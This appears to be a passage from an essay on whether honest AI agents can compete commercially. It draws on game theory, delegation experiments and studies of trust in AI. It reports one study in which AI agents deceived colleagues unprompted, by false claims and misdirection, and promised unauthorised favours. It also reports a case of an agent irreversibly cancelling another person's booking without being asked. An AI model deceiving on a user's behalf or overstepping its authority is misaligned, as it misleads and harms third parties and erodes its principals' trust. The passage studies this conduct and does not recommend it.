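The result also depends on how well agents can tell the AI from a counterfeit. Suppose that nearly everyone uses the AI, and that each copy recognises a genuine partner with probability *g*, mistakes a counterfeit for a genuine partner with probability *f*, and otherwise defects. Two genuine agents then average 2 + 2*g* each, and a counterfeit that always defects averages 2 + 4*f*, so the genuine AI does better only if *g* is more than twice *f*. Constrained maximisers face the same condition when nearly everyone is constrained, and people do not judge one another well enough to meet it. Software that recognises 95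 per cent of genuine agents and accepts 5 per cent of counterfeits meets it easily.

A principled AI can compete with opportunists if it is selective about its partners. But this does little to reward human honesty, because honest and dishonest owners would earn the same from the same AI. Honest people without the AI would fare badly, because it would treat them as cheats. A less exclusive version could cooperate with anyone whose honesty it can verify, but it would have more chances to make mistakes.

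Helping only cooperators may not be best for society as a whole. *Discriminatory or Samaritan* (2023) models AI agents that play the prisoner's dilemma with people, rather than on their behalf. Agents that helped everyone, including defectors, could produce more human cooperation than agents that helped only cooperators, especially in societies where people were slow to copy whoever was doing better. Where people copied success quickly, the selective agents produced more cooperation. A firm choosing an AI to protect its own profits would have no reason to consider these effects on society.

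### What principals ask for

Experiments on delegation suggest that many principals would like an agent with few scruples. Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues (2025), in *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour*, had people instruct machines to do tasks that rewarded cheating. People asked for more cheating when they could set a general goal or supply training examples than when they had to specify each action. Machines were also much more likely than human delegates to carry out fully dishonest instructions.

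Some people seem to want to profit from a lie without having to ask for it. An intent-aligned AI that guesses what they want would suit them well, but a value-laden one would not. *Delegation to artificial agents fosters prosocial behaviors in the collective risk dilemma* describes similar evidence about human agents. In an experiment by Hamman, Loewenstein and Weber, principals chose someone to decide how much of their money to give away, and they tended to choose the agents who gave least. According to the paper's title, delegating to artificial agents has the opposite effect in a group dilemma, so delegation does not always make people less generous.

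None of this shows that principals would reject an honest AI in a negotiation. The people who received the gifts could not refuse to deal with a mean agent. An honest agent has a commercial advantage only when the other side can see its honesty and respond to it, and these experiments did not include that condition.

Current agents are often dishonest on behalf of a principal who has not asked them to be. *Trilemma* (Taraz, Kumar and Abdelnabi, 2026) simulated a company in which AI agents divided up work for four employees. Two of them, Alice and Carol, had each told a colleague in confidence that they wanted to avoid working with Bob because he had harassed them, but one of them had to work with him. Their agents could read these messages and had been told to keep them private, while another agent kept asking why each of them preferred the other task.

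An agent could stay honest by declining to give a reason or by accepting the work with Bob. Among 140 agents based on seven models with public weights, 135 tried to avoid Bob, and 107 of those misled their colleagues, although nobody had told any agent to deceive. Forty-one made false claims, for example about how well their employee suited the other task, and the other 66 offered a true consideration as though it were the real reason.

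Two models with private weights did better, though not consistently. Four of the 20 Claude Opus 5 agents made false claims and 11 misdirected. GPT-5.6 Sol made false claims in two of 20 cases and said nothing deceptive in 11. But when the researchers gave Alice's agent a convenient excuse, a meeting it could easily have moved, GPT-5.6 Sol presented the meeting as fixed in eight of ten runs.

The experiment also bears on whether a counterparty can rely on verified instructions. A strong instruction about confidentiality cut the share of agents that revealed the wish to avoid Bob from 71 per cent to 1 per cent. Adding an instruction never to lie on the employee's behalf did not make the agents more honest. Of 100 agents in each condition, 30 made false claims with the instruction and 28 without it, so a counterparty who had verified it would have had little reason to feel safer.

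The deception did not serve the principals especially well either. Only 16 of the 70 runs ended with both tasks properly staffed, and the rest usually failed because neither agent would give way. Across all nine models, 31 of 180 agents promised favours that their employees had not authorised. Many people would forgive a lie that protects someone from a harasser, so the deception rates are weak evidence of how the same models would behave in a sale. Taraz and colleagues tested only this scenario and do not claim that the figures apply to others.

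They also cite a real case from August 2026. A man asked his agent whether it could move him up the waiting list for a gym class. The agent cancelled another member's reservation without being asked to, and could not undo it. An AI with some regard for people other than its user would have served him better, even though no deal was at stake.

### How counterparties treat AI

A value-laden AI has to be visible to win any trust, but being visibly an AI may currently be a handicap. In *Generative AI Triggers Welfare-Reducing Decisions in Humans* (2024), participants played trust games and similar games with partners whose decisions came from a person or an AI. They trusted a human decision-maker 73 per cent of the time and an AI 62 per cent. They also returned less when an AI had decided to trust them.

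*Adverse reactions to the use of large language models in social interactions*, which appears to be a later version of the same study, reports that participants who could secretly hand decisions to the AI did so 41 per cent of the time on average. In that condition, payoffs were no lower than when everyone knew they were dealing with a person. A principal with an ordinary AI may therefore do best to hide it, whereas one with an honest AI has to reveal it and then overcome people's distrust of AI in general.

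We can't infer from this general distrust how people would treat an AI whose honesty they had verified. People do distinguish between AIs. *Warmth and competence in human-agent cooperation* (2022) had people play alongside several artificial agents and examined how each agent's perceived warmth and competence affected which partner they preferred, apart from the agent's score. Unless people could check whether an agent was honest, a preference for warmth would help a dishonest agent that seemed warm as much as an honest one.

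The counterparty may also be a language model with its own biases. *Social Priors* (2026) trained models on either favourable or unfavourable descriptions of people who use AI assistants. The models then played a trust game in which they could send up to $10 to another player. After ten exchanges in which the partner had reciprocated, models trained on the unfavourable descriptions sent an average of $7.30 to a person described in general terms, but only $3.70 to someone who used an AI assistant. Models trained on the favourable descriptions sent about $8.60 to both. A counterparty with the unfavourable training would trust an honest principal who used an AI much less than his record warranted.

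Sales figures cannot show whether principals want AI with strict principles, because a firm may choose a model for its coding ability or price. A better test would offer principals two agents of equal skill and price, one of which refuses to cheat, and tell counterparties which one they face. If counterparties could decline to deal, the principals' choices after many rounds would show whether they valued the extra deals more than the chance to cheat.
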